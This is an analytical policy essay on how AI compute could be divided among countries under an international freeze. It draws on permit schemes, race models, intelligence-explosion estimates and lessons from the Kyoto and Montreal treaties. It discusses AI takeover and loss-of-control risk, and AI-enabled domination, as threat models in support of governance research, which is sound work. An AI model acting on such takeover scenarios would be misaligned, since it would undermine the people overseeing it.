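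Growth in total compute makes the first split much easier to accept. Forethought estimates that the total increases about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. On those figures, the United States would have more than 4,000 times as much compute, even though its share fell by more than half. Under a real freeze, its share could fall only if it lost chips. Plan A avoids this problem by allowing a vast stock of hardware, but that much hardware creates other dangers.

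Permits would spread income more widely than they would spread ownership. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (September 2026), Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka compared Plan A's scheme to a tax on compute and robots that funds a basic income. They noted that a narrow group would still own the machines, but that its members would find it harder to evade payment because they would have to buy permits before building anything.

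In their model, when foreigners own part of a country's AI and machinery, part of the income goes abroad. A lagging country with a large entitlement but little money might fill its entitlement with American-owned data centres. It would get the permit revenue, and perhaps some taxes and jobs, but the profits would go to the American owners.

### Permits weighted by risk

Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (February 2026) proposes a different market, in permits for training compute. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute they could use over a given period. Developers would need permits for the compute they used in these runs, and could trade the permits.

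The number of permits a developer needed would also depend on safety. Permit requirements would be adjusted by a multiplier based on independent evaluations, so a developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute. If the multiplier were 0.8 for a careful developer and 1.5 for a careless one, the training run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example would need permits for 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in the first case and about 5.3 × 10^26 in the second. Random audits and rising penalties are meant to make cheating more expensive than complying.

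Christoph doesn't give each country a share. The richest companies, most of them American, would probably buy most of the permits. Poorer countries would benefit from the auction revenue, which could pay for auditors, evaluation facilities and other safety work in places that lack them. Governments could also agree to recognise one another's audits, so that developers wouldn't have to repeat them in every country. This would help a country like Kenya supervise AI but do little to help it build AI.

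Who gets the auction revenue depends on who runs the auctions. If every government kept the revenue from its own developers, most of the money would go to countries that are already ahead. An international body could distribute it more widely, but the United States would then be sending abroad money raised from its own companies. The multiplier might also penalise newcomers, whose safety teams would have less experience. That is reasonable if their systems are more dangerous, but it would make catching up more expensive.

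Christoph acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm and that developers might split their work to stay below the thresholds. He also points out that the European carbon market issued too many permits at first and that their price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and emissions covered by the scheme have fallen roughly 47 percent. An AI regulator would have less room for such a mistake, because a model trained in a lax year would still exist after the rules became strict.

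Neither Plan A nor Christoph's market moves countries towards equal shares per person by a set date. No published AI proposal seems to contain a complete schedule for doing so.

### What equal shares per person would do

The following calculation is an illustration and not anyone's proposal. It applies the linear convergence formula, with a fixed starting share, to the October 2025 chip counts for the United States (about 340 million people), China (about 1,410 million) and the other six G7 members (together about 445 million). It holds these populations and the total of 1,389,000 H100-equivalents constant.

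| Progress towards equal shares | United States | China | Other G7 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,079,000 (78%) | 231,000 (17%) | 79,000 (6%) |
| 25% | 863,000 (62%) | 396,000 (29%) | 130,000 (9%) |
| 50% | 647,000 (47%) | 562,000 (40%) | 180,000 (13%) |
| 75% | 431,000 (31%) | 727,000 (52%) | 231,000 (17%) |
| 100% | 215,000 (15%) | 892,000 (64%) | 282,000 (20%) |

The United States and China would reach equal shares of 43 percent each about 56 percent of the way through the schedule, which would be year 11 if it lasted 20 years. By the end, the United States would have lost 80 percent of its entitlement, and China would have about four times as much as the United States, close to the reverse of today's ratio.

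Equal shares per person would give China four times as much compute as the United States, reversing the American lead instead of ending it. A larger national total matters more for AI than for emissions. If every Chinese and American citizen could emit the same amount, China's larger total would not give it much power over the United States, because people would use most of it for heating, food and transport. But a government can combine its country's chips in a few large projects, and those projects depend on the national total.

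The counts leave out most of the world's chips and people. A rougher calculation can include everyone by using Epoch AI's estimate that 72 percent of AI compute is in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If compute were divided by population, with 8.2 billion people in the world, the American share would fall to 4 percent and China's would rise to 17 percent. The two shares would cross later, at 16 percent each, about 83 percent of the way to that division. All other countries together would go from 18 percent to 79 percent, and India, as the most populous country, would have the largest entitlement.

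The climate version of the plan would allow India to sell most of its chip entitlement to American companies. If it did, the schedule would change who got paid but leave most of the hardware where it is. That could work well for countries that want income more than compute. It would be less likely to work between the United States and China, since neither would want to sell its rival entitlements that would help it get ahead.

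The American cut would also fall on private owners. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticises Plan A for imagining that an alarmed president could quickly reorganise the country's compute. Companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts would hear property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Chips become obsolete quickly, so companies could make part of the cut by not replacing old ones, but Chinese companies would be buying new ones in the meantime.

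### Why the United States and China have no obvious meeting point

Negotiators often settle on a rule because it is simple and each side can imagine the other accepting it. The two simplest rules for dividing chips are to allocate them in proportion to existing holdings or equally per person. China would have good reason to refuse the first, and the United States the second.

The positions would change for robots. China is ahead in industrial robots, so the United States would object to a robot cap based on existing numbers, while a rule based on population could reduce China's lead. In a negotiation over both caps, as in Plan A, each government would be tempted to defend one principle for chips and the opposite one for robots. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

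One possible bargain would allocate both compute and robots according to what countries already have. The United States would keep its lead in compute and China its lead in robots, so each would get something from the same rule. Other countries would stay behind in both.

Forethought thinks Plan A gives China too much. China would come much closer to the United States in compute, and because the plan makes all algorithms public, it would catch up in those too. If the deal then broke down, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race. Forethought doesn't consider this a decisive objection, since it expects the plan to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the chance of Chinese dominance. But it would like a version that better preserves the present balance of AI power, though China would have less reason to sign it.

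### Shares per state and shares by economic output

Each country could also get an equal share, much as each has one vote in the UN General Assembly. Each of the eight countries in the chip calculation would then get about 174,000 H100-equivalents. The United States would lose 84 percent of what it has and China would lose 25 percent, while the other G7 members' combined share would rise from 6 to 75 percent. This rule has even less chance of being adopted than equal shares per person, because the two countries whose consent matters most would both lose chips.

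Dividing the world's 16 million operating H100-equivalents equally among the 193 UN members would give each about 83,000. Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, would have eight per inhabitant, while India would have one for every 17,600 people. An equal vote protects a small state from larger ones, but Tuvalu has very few people who want to use AI. Its government would probably rent out its share, much as some small states let foreign shipowners register ships under their flags.

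Equal shares per state would also favor blocs. The 27 members of the European Union would together hold 14 percent of the total, while the United States would hold half a percent. Abecassis and colleagues propose pooling for middle-sized economies, which could make modest national shares useful under other rules too. They argue in a blueprint published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) that the combined compute would probably be enough for frontier models in the next few years, but that keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment. A freeze would remove the problem of keeping up, since the frontier would no longer be moving.

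A third rule would set each country's share by its economic output. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses this benchmark, putting Europe at about 5 percent of the world's compute and about 25 percent of the world's economic output. In the scenario's more hopeful ending, Europe aims for 15 percent of compute by 2031, on the way to a share in line with its economy. This is a goal for building data centres, but negotiators could use the same measure to divide a cap.

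The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output and China about a sixth. If compute were divided by economic output, the United States would give up most of its advantage but remain slightly ahead, and China would gain. Output is therefore a more plausible compromise between the two than population. But the rule would be hard to defend to other countries, because it gives the most to those that are already rich. If AI made its owners much richer, their claim to compute would also grow every year.

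### Sharing benefits instead of entitlements

Governments that cannot agree on who may own the chips might still agree on who should gain from them. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe three ways of doing this:

- Sharing resources, such as compute, data, trained staff and knowledge of training methods.
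- Sharing access to finished systems, through applications, paid connections to a company's models, or models that anyone can download.
- Sharing money, such as part of AI companies' profits or of the tax revenue from them.

Resources come closest to an entitlement because a country can build things with them. Dennis and colleagues suggest that states could create a common pool of compute, as European countries did with particle physics equipment at CERN, or subsidise cloud computing for developers in poorer countries. Under a cap, the pool could exclude large training runs. Access and money are easier to reconcile with a cap, though access helps little without basic infrastructure. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and only 37 percent of those in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

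Sponsors of benefit sharing have different reasons for it. Some want to speed up growth in poor countries. Others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate technology in their own way, without undue foreign influence. Leading states may want allies, customers or support for their preferred rules. These aims can conflict: a contract that ties a government to one American cloud company helps the United States gain a customer but makes that government less able to set its own technology policy.

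The most useful feature of benefit sharing for a cap is that leading countries can make it conditional. Only countries that joined an AI agreement and accepted its safety rules would receive benefits. Dennis and colleagues compare this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the dangers. Sharing money could also make countries less inclined to race, because losing the race would leave them less badly off. Sharing technology might do the opposite. In some models of AI competition, a country helped close to the frontier may join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

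The sums offered so far are small. The American Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million for training and wider access in developing countries. At the 2025 price quoted earlier, about $31,000 per H100, that would buy roughly 3,200 chips, while Nigeria's equal-per-person share of the world's operating chips would be about 450,000. Benefit sharing could be far more generous, and would need to be to serve as an alternative to entitlements.

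The deeper objection to sharing benefits is that it may leave countries just as dependent or make them more so. A leading state could break its promise after other countries had built their plans around it, leaving them more vulnerable than before. It could also threaten to cut off the benefits to win concessions on other issues. Dennis and colleagues list the ability to adjust or withdraw cloud compute as an advantage, because it lets providers tailor their support. The same ability could let a foreign government switch off the systems that a recipient country's hospitals use.

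According to Dennis and colleagues, many technology transfers under Kyoto's scheme for projects in developing countries came with restrictive intellectual property clauses, which made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology to local needs. They worry that AI providers might similarly forbid recipients to develop competing models. Under a cap, though, the bargain would require some restriction of that kind, because recipients would be giving up frontier development in exchange for the benefits.

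A recipient would therefore need some protection in case the benefits stopped. The Montreal Protocol is lenient towards developing countries that receive too little support, but an AI agreement could not safely let a country exceed the ceiling because a payment was missed. Safer protections would include money that the leaders paid into an independent fund in advance, or chips inside the recipient's own borders for running approved models. The chips would bring back a limited form of entitlement, and a government could keep using them after its relations with Washington or Beijing soured.

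## Whether convergence undermines the safety reason for a freeze

Convergence suits the climate problem because warming depends on total emissions, whichever country they come from. If India emits ten million tonnes more carbon dioxide and Germany ten million tonnes less, the planet warms by the same amount. But a single AI system might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and restraint in another country would not offset the harm.

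Suppose two countries share 100 units of compute, 90 in the leading country and 10 in the other, and move to 50 each. If the units were tonnes of carbon dioxide, the move would not affect warming. But if each country used its whole share of compute for a single training run, the number of dangerous systems would depend on how much compute makes a system dangerous. Convergence would remove the only dangerous system if the threshold were 60 units but add a second if it were 40, and the convergence formula gives the same shares in both cases.

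Whether convergence undermines the safety reason for a freeze depends on how the risk arises. The risk might depend on how capable the most advanced system is, how many developers are at the frontier, how hard they compete, or how many chips there are in total. Probably all of these matter to some degree.

### If the risk depends on the best system

If the risk depends only on the most capable system, a country that catches up without passing it adds no risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety knowledge advances at a slower, constant speed. There is a risk of disaster only when the leading firm goes beyond what safety knowledge can handle, and that risk can grow as the gap widens. The weaker firm's capability doesn't affect the risk.

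One equilibrium in the model closely resembles a catch-up allowance. The leader stops at a point it chooses, and the follower keeps racing until it catches up. The leader loses profit to a stronger rival but faces no extra danger.

In the model, however, a system beyond the safe level continues to create risk after its developer stops, until safety knowledge catches up with it. Suppose safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed of development and the leader stops six months of full-speed progress past the safe level. Safety knowledge will need a year to catch up. A follower seven months behind will reach the leader's level after seven months, while the leader's system is still unsafe.

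In the model, this second unsafe system adds no risk, which is hard to believe if the two firms make different mistakes. Letting a firm catch up is clearly harmless only if systems at the ceiling are already safe.

### If every developer adds a risk

Suppose instead that each frontier developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n developers causes one in a given year is 1 − 0.98^n, or about 4 percent for two developers and 18 percent for ten. Over ten years, the chance is 33 percent for two and 87 percent for ten. For ten developers to pose the same yearly risk as two, each would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.4 percent.

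The risks from different developers might not be independent. If every developer used the same training method and it had a hidden flaw, they might all succeed or fail together, and ten developers would be little more dangerous than one. Inexperienced newcomers could also be more dangerous than the leaders.

The level of the ceiling matters much more than the exact number of developers. If each developer at the ceiling had a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, ten of them would have a combined yearly risk of about one in 10,000, which might be acceptable for the sake of a fairer agreement. But governments that froze AI at today's frontier because the next step might be catastrophic could hardly be confident that the risk at the frontier was already that low, so they would have a good safety reason to limit the number of countries that reached it.

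### If competition makes developers careless

Extra competitors might also make one another less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that it succeeds rather than causing a disaster.

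A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. They also derived formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three formulas to two illustrative cases.

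| What each team knows | Skill matters little, high enmity (μ = 1, e = 1): two teams | Five teams | Skill matters a lot, moderate enmity (μ = 5, e = 0.5): two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception in the table arises because teams that know only their own capability take risks only if they are weak. The winner of a five-team race is less likely to be weak than the winner of a smaller race. This exception probably wouldn't apply under an AI agreement, because inspectors would reveal a lot about each country's capability.

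In the model, when every team's capability is public, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 50 percent risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 gives a 90 percent risk. Catch-up shrinks the lead, but it might also reduce enmity if countries that received fair terms cared less about who won. An agreement that halved the lead would have to halve enmity to keep the risk the same.

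These results apply to a race that somebody will win. A ceiling that reliably kept everyone from building the winning system would remove the reason to cut corners. The model is therefore mainly a reason to worry about catching up under a ceiling that governments expect to collapse or be lifted soon.

A newer model separates the number of competitors from the lack of a common rule. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a catastrophe at any AI company destroys the value of all of them, but arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. Among N competing companies, each accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers a measure of total risk by at least

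Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With Gan's numbers, this hurdle is 5.0 percentage points a month for two companies, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. For a rule that binds all the companies, the hurdle is only 0.25, because nobody loses the prize when everyone slows down equally.

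In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Under a common rule it is 6 percent. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the pattern is more informative than the levels. The model also assumes that adding a company creates no extra danger at a given speed, so the increase comes entirely from companies moving faster. If a common rule controlled everyone's speed, extra companies would add no risk in this version of the model. When Gan instead gave each company its own fixed hazard, the total risk rose with every company added, from one to five.

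Convergence under a fixed chip budget would divide the same resources among more developers. Gan cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which such a division shifts resources towards speed.

Competition doesn't always lead to a race, though. Suppose two equal firms can expect profits to grow by 10 percent a year if both race, and by 5 percent if both go only as fast as safety knowledge allows. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both do better by holding back if racing carries an effective disaster risk of at least 5 percent a year. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Being level with a rival is therefore less dangerous if both sides recognise the danger and care about it. Governments might not, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a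 rival seemed unacceptable.

The models also give different results on openness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information increases the danger, because a team that sees a close rival has more reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch and respond. A multi-year agreement would be closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model.

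Gan's model favours openness even more. If every company published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. This suggests that countries would race less if they caught up through shared research than if each built its own secret programme. But Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who would be the main parties to an international cap. Published methods would also remain available if the agreement collapsed.

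### If more chips make a collapse more dangerous

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique of Plan A, worries most about the hardware the plan would allow. Plan A pauses software progress just before an intelligence explosion, in which AI would rapidly improve its own successors, but it lets the world's compute keep growing. Davidson compares the new data centres to dry tinder piled beside a fire, because if the agreement fails, the intelligence explosion would be much faster than it would have been without the agreement.

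He uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. After a 100-fold increase in compute by 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. After another 100-fold increase by 2040, it would take less than a day. Companies could also research new algorithms that the agreement prohibited them from using. These would accumulate, and a government that broke the agreement could use them all immediately.

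Davidson thinks this matters little if AI would almost certainly cause extinction without a deal. It matters much more if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, because Plan A could create the danger it was meant to avoid. Whether a shortage would prevent one is uncertain, but Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls compute bottlenecks one of the strongest objections to the idea that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion.

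Plan A calls for destroying the new data centres if the agreement fails. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, acknowledged that a renewed race could otherwise start with 10 or even 100 times as much compute. If the deal collapses, he wants the world to return roughly to where it was before.

Davidson doubts this would work. Inspectors might take days to notice a violation, by which time the cheating country could have copied its models elsewhere. The other country would also have to choose to attack, knowing it would probably lose its own data centres in return.

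Catch-up would make such a response harder to organise. If Europe reached the frontier, some of its data centres might be within reach of the United States and others of China. The United States would then have to rely on China to destroy part of Europe's compute, and Davidson points out that China and Europe could cheat together.

One reader of Forethought's post replied that Davidson's figures overstate the speed-up, because some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce a result, take the same time however many chips are available. This is a good reason to doubt that a year of progress would fit into a day, but even an explosion that took a month could move faster than an international agreement's procedures. A long pause might still make a later explosion safer, if researchers used the time to learn how to control AI.

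Davidson leans towards the opposite approach of banning new chips and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could add hardware later if this proved a mistake, but they would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres already built. A comment on Forethought's site objected that software progress is less predictable and harder to govern than chips. For example, somebody might discover a method that needed far less compute. Davidson acknowledges the related problem that new software could leak to secret projects.

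Convergence doesn't have to increase the number of chips. With a fixed world total, equal shares per person would leave no country with more than about 18 percent of compute, compared with America's 72 percent today. By the AI Futures Project's rule, a project with a quarter as much compute would take about 2.6 times as long to go through an intelligence explosion. But more countries would be able to attempt one. If China instead matched the American stock while the United States kept all its chips, the world total would rise by 62 percent.

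### Whether the leaders can come down

Countries could converge in three ways. The leaders could come down, the others could rise to a fixed ceiling, or both could move.

| Source of risk | Leaders come down | Others rise to a fixed ceiling | Both move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system | Falls | No change | Falls somewhat |
| Number of frontier developers | Rises, but their systems are weaker | Rises | Rises, with somewhat weaker systems |
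| Competition | Leads shrink, but there is less to win | Leads shrink | Leads shrink |
| World chip stock | Falls | Rises | Can stay constant |

Bringing the leaders down looks safest, and it is possible for chips, because governments could prevent companies from replacing old hardware or require them to switch some of it off. It is much harder for models. A company can delete a model it has kept private, but inspectors would struggle to prove that no copy remained. Nobody can recall models with public weights, so a ceiling below the best of them would constrain the countries that obeyed it without removing the capability from anyone willing to cheat.

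Knowledge is even harder to give up. Engineers who have built a system know which methods worked and which wasted months, so they could probably build it again more cheaply. Limits that are equal on paper would hide this advantage, and the other countries would have good reason to ask for access to the leaders' safety research, even if not to all their methods.

Letting other countries rise to a fixed ceiling would be easiest, because nobody would have to give up an existing system. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so China might take longer to catch up than its seven-month lag suggests. A freeze would give safety researchers some of that extra time before a second country reached the ceiling.

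The parties could choose different paths for capability and chips. They could set a fixed ceiling on capability, which the countries behind would be free to reach, while national shares of chips converged under a constant world total. This would not add hardware or depend on the leading countries losing knowledge they already have, but it would still increase the number of frontier developers.

### A ceiling that has to fall

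Scher and colleagues reported a threefold yearly improvement in training methods. At that rate, a FLOP ceiling meant to keep capability constant would have to fall 243-fold (3^5) in five years. It would have to fall 32-fold if the annual improvement were only twofold, and more than 3,000-fold if AI's growing role in research raised the improvement to fivefold.

Catch-up schedules normally raise a latecomer's limit, while the safe ceiling falls as methods improve. The next table uses the threefold rate to illustrate this. The safe ceiling starts at 10^25 FLOP, and the latecomer's limit starts at 10^24 FLOP per training run. One schedule raises that limit by the same percentage each year until it reaches the original ceiling in year 5. The other takes the fraction of the original ceiling that the first schedule allows each year and applies it to the falling ceiling.

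| Year | Safe ceiling (FLOP) | Latecomer's limit, set in advance | Latecomer's limit, as a fraction of the safe ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^22 |

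The limit set in advance becomes unsafe after about a year and a half. By year 5, the latecomer could legally build a system that would have taken 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP to train at the start. Under the other schedule, the latecomer's permitted compute falls 24-fold even though it goes from a tenth of the ceiling to equality, which its government could find hard to explain at home. Contraction and convergence has a milder version of this problem, because a country's entitlement can shrink even while its share is growing.

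A ban on research into better training methods would slow the fall but probably not stop it. There could also be reasons to raise the ceiling. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) suggest raising a regulatory threshold if models above it turn out to pose little risk. Society might also become better at withstanding attacks and accidents. Heim and Koessler are discussing thresholds for closer oversight, though. They advise against using training compute alone to decide what precautions a model needs, and a treaty ceiling would rely on it more heavily than they think is justified.

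Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can have the same effect as 5 to 20 times more training compute. A country could therefore stay under the ceiling during training and later go well past the capability level it was meant to limit. An agreement that allowed catch-up would need capability tests as well as a FLOP limit, and the tests would have to be repeated whenever a developer substantially changed a model.

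The same problem affects a chip freeze. If methods become three times as efficient each year, then in five years today's chips could do work that would take 243 times as many chips with today's methods. Dividing a constant stock more equally would therefore still give a growing number of countries the means to build a dangerous system.

### The danger of a single developer

Catch-up also has a safety argument in its favour. If one developer's AI were far ahead, the people who controlled it might be able to dominate everyone else. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez that he feared "giant armies of supergeniuses controlled by a few CEOs", or perhaps by one president. He therefore wants other companies and countries to reach the frontier during the pause.

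He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which are useful against foreign enemies but would not help a president much in domestic politics. Superintelligence would help with both, so people in the leading country also have a reason to want competitors, since their own government could use a monopoly against them.

Spreading AI across countries would solve only part of this problem. If ten governments each controlled one developer, they might prevent one another from dominating the world, but each could still dominate its own citizens. Kokotajlo's proposal goes further: it would have several companies in several countries and require them to publish the values they trained into their AI.

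Davidson also fears a dictator but draws a different conclusion. He worries that if the agreement collapses and a stronger China wins the race, a single dictator would probably rule the world. Whether catch-up guards against domination therefore depends partly on how long the agreement lasts.

This benefit has to outweigh the extra risk of accidents. In the earlier example, one developer had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and five would have a combined chance of almost 10 percent. If domination would be as bad as an accident, adding the four developers would be worthwhile only if it reduced the yearly chance of domination by nearly eight percentage points. With a much safer ceiling, a small reduction would be enough. People who worry about domination therefore have as much reason to want a low ceiling as people who worry about accidents do.

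### When convergence and a freeze are compatible

Equal shares of chips fit the safety rationale for a freeze only if there is also a ceiling. Even then, much depends on whether the parties can show that systems at the ceiling are safe enough for many countries to build. If they can, letting other countries catch up does little to weaken the reason for the freeze. Otherwise, a freeze at the current frontier may still be better than a race, but it becomes more dangerous with each additional country that reaches the frontier.

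Countries could reduce that danger by catching up together. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge, because this reduces their number and their enmity. Ten countries could share the ownership and results of two laboratories instead of building ten. Their influence and benefits would be more equal, without eight extra places where an accident could happen. Each country would have to trust its partners, which would probably be easier for the middle-sized economies than for the United States and China.

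The parties would also have to define a latecomer's limit as a fraction of the ceiling, and allow a technical body to lower the ceiling without renegotiating the whole agreement. Any growth in one country's chips would need an equal cut elsewhere. If training methods continued to improve, even a constant total might be too high, and the parties would have to reduce it as climate negotiators reduce an emissions budget.

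Latecomers would need to meet the same safety standards as the leaders before each increase in their caps, so they could not be sure when the increases would come. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries fixed dates, which let them plan. Promising a country a larger training run in 2030 would be unsafe if no one yet knew whether that country could control the resulting system. But if the increase depended on passing a safety test, the leaders could use the test to keep competitors out. Latecomers would have good reason to insist on helping to choose the testers and on putting the leaders' existing systems through the same test.

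## Whether a convergence schedule would be kept

A convergence schedule might run for 20 or 40 years, so governments that never signed it would have to carry out most of its steps. Shorter commitments of this kind have had very different results under ozone and climate treaties. Nearly all developing countries met their Montreal Protocol deadlines, but the United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol before it took effect, and Canada withdrew just before the first commitment period ended.

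### The countries Kyoto lost

On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0, with five senators not voting, for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). The senators opposed any agreement that set new limits for industrialised countries without also scheduling limits for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The sponsors had complained that the Berlin Mandate "specifically exempts" developing countries from new commitments (Congressional Record, 1997).

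The vote did not bind the president, but ratifying a treaty requires the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Bill Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate. George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001, citing the exemption of China and India and the cost to the economy.

The senators wanted developing countries to have limits, but did not insist that those limits be as strict as America's. A convergence schedule might have met that demand, because it gives every country a limit from the first year. But it would also have required deeper American cuts, which would have strengthened the objection about economic harm.

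Canada did ratify Kyoto, with a target of 6 percent below its 1990 emissions. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. According to IISD (2011), a research institute that follows environmental talks, Kent said that Kyoto "will not work" because it did not commit the United States and China to cuts. He added that the decision formalised his government's position since 2006 that it would not implement the treaty. Canadian emissions were by then about 17 percent above their 1990 level, and Kent put the cost of complying at C$14 billion. China's exemption was a convenient reason to leave, but probably not the only one.

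Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol took effect on 15 December 2012, a year after it gave notice and 16 days before the first commitment period ended, according to a United Nations notice (2011). Canada paid no penalty. DW's *Quitting Kyoto* (2011) reported that China, which had no target of its own, heavily criticised the decision. Dawn's *Canada withdraws from Kyoto Protocol* (2011) reported that no other country had formally renounced the treaty, but Japan and Russia had joined Canada in refusing new Kyoto commitments.

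China's carbon dioxide emissions nearly tripled between 1997 and 2012, and the world's rose by more than 40 percent. The negotiators of 1992 had expected poor countries to emit more, but had made no arrangements for those that became rich. The parties later added a few small European states, such as Malta and Cyprus, to Annex I at their own request. South Korea joined the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in 1996 but stayed off the list. Singapore and Qatar also stayed off it.

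### What Kyoto did to emissions

Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that took part throughout the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period complied, though nine of them had to use allowances or credits from elsewhere. This compliance is weak evidence of the protocol's effect, because industry in the former communist countries had collapsed before 1997 and most of those countries would have met their targets without any climate policy.

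Measuring Kyoto's effect means estimating what would have happened without the treaty. One difficulty, according to the economist Felbermayr, is that countries chose whether to join, and those that did may have been planning to cut emissions anyway. Felbermayr and Rahel Aichele therefore used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on Kyoto targets. Joining the court reflects a government's willingness to sign treaties but should not directly affect its emissions.

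In slides on this work, Felbermayr (2018) compares 1995–2000 with 2004–2007. Kyoto reduced emissions inside the committed countries by about 7 percent, according to the published study. It did not reduce their carbon footprints, which count the emissions caused by everything a country consumes, including imports.

The difference came from trade. Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, estimated that Kyoto raised the carbon contained in committed countries' imports from uncommitted ones by about 8 percent, and the carbon intensity of those imports by about 3 percent. So roughly five points of the increase came from importing more and three from importing dirtier goods. An earlier version of the paper used trade and emissions data for 12 sectors in 38 countries from 1995 to 2005. China joined the World Trade Organization in the middle of this period, in December 2001,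 so the estimate is sound only if committed and uncommitted countries would have increased their imports from places like China at similar rates without Kyoto.

Other researchers find less of this movement of emissions abroad, which economists call leakage. *The effects of the Kyoto Protocol on the carbon trade balance* attributes three-quarters of the leakage to metals, machinery and transport equipment. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the EU's carbon market, Europe's main tool for meeting its Kyoto target, had moved manufacturing emissions abroad. But permits were cheap for much of the period they studied, and factories received many of them free, so a stricter cap might have moved more emissions.

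Even the 7 percent estimate is disputed. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) compared major emitters with groups of countries without Kyoto targets, weighted so that their combined emissions had previously followed the same path, and found very little evidence that the targets reduced emissions. Nada Maamoun (2019) used a related method and again found a reduction of about 7 percent. Even in the more favourable studies, Kyoto reduced domestic emissions only modestly, and some or all of those emissions may have moved abroad.

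AI work could move much more easily than steelmaking, because a developer can rent distant chips over the internet. If latecomers' chip entitlements grew while American ones shrank, American companies could run their projects in the latecomers' data centres. Inspectors would therefore have to record who uses the chips as well as where they are.

### How developing countries used Montreal's extra time

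Developing countries' use of CFCs kept growing into the mid-1990s, as the Montreal Protocol allowed. They then had to freeze it in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 percent by 2007 and end it in 2010, apart from a few exemptions such as asthma inhalers. Nearly all of them met these deadlines, and China stopped producing CFCs for ordinary uses in 2007, two and a half years early.

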